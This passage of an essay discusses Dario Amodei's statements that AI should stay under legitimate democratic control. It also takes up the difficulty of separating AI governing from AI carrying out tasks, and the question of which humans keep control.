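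Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post. Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. His denial and the Axios report could both be accurate, since a company's employees need not share its chief executive's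 views.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he thinks that giving it more freedom to carry out tasks, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs, is often clearly desirable and will save many lives, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

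The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Scoring welfare applications looks like a task, yet the scores influence whom the government investigates. Writing software is also a task, but Anthropic says Claude already wrote more than 90% of its code in September and is speeding up the development of the next model. If people hand over enough such tasks, AI may end up governing a good deal without anyone having decided that it should. Robbins's test may work better because it depends on whether a system's output amounts to a judgement about what is good, however small the task.

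Wang and Altman want humans to stay in control, but their quoted statements don't specify which humans. The landlord could sincerely promise never to let his software make his decisions, and his tenants would gain nothing from that promise. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes does address the tenants' complaint, and a public authority with the power to block his company's models would give that appeal some force.
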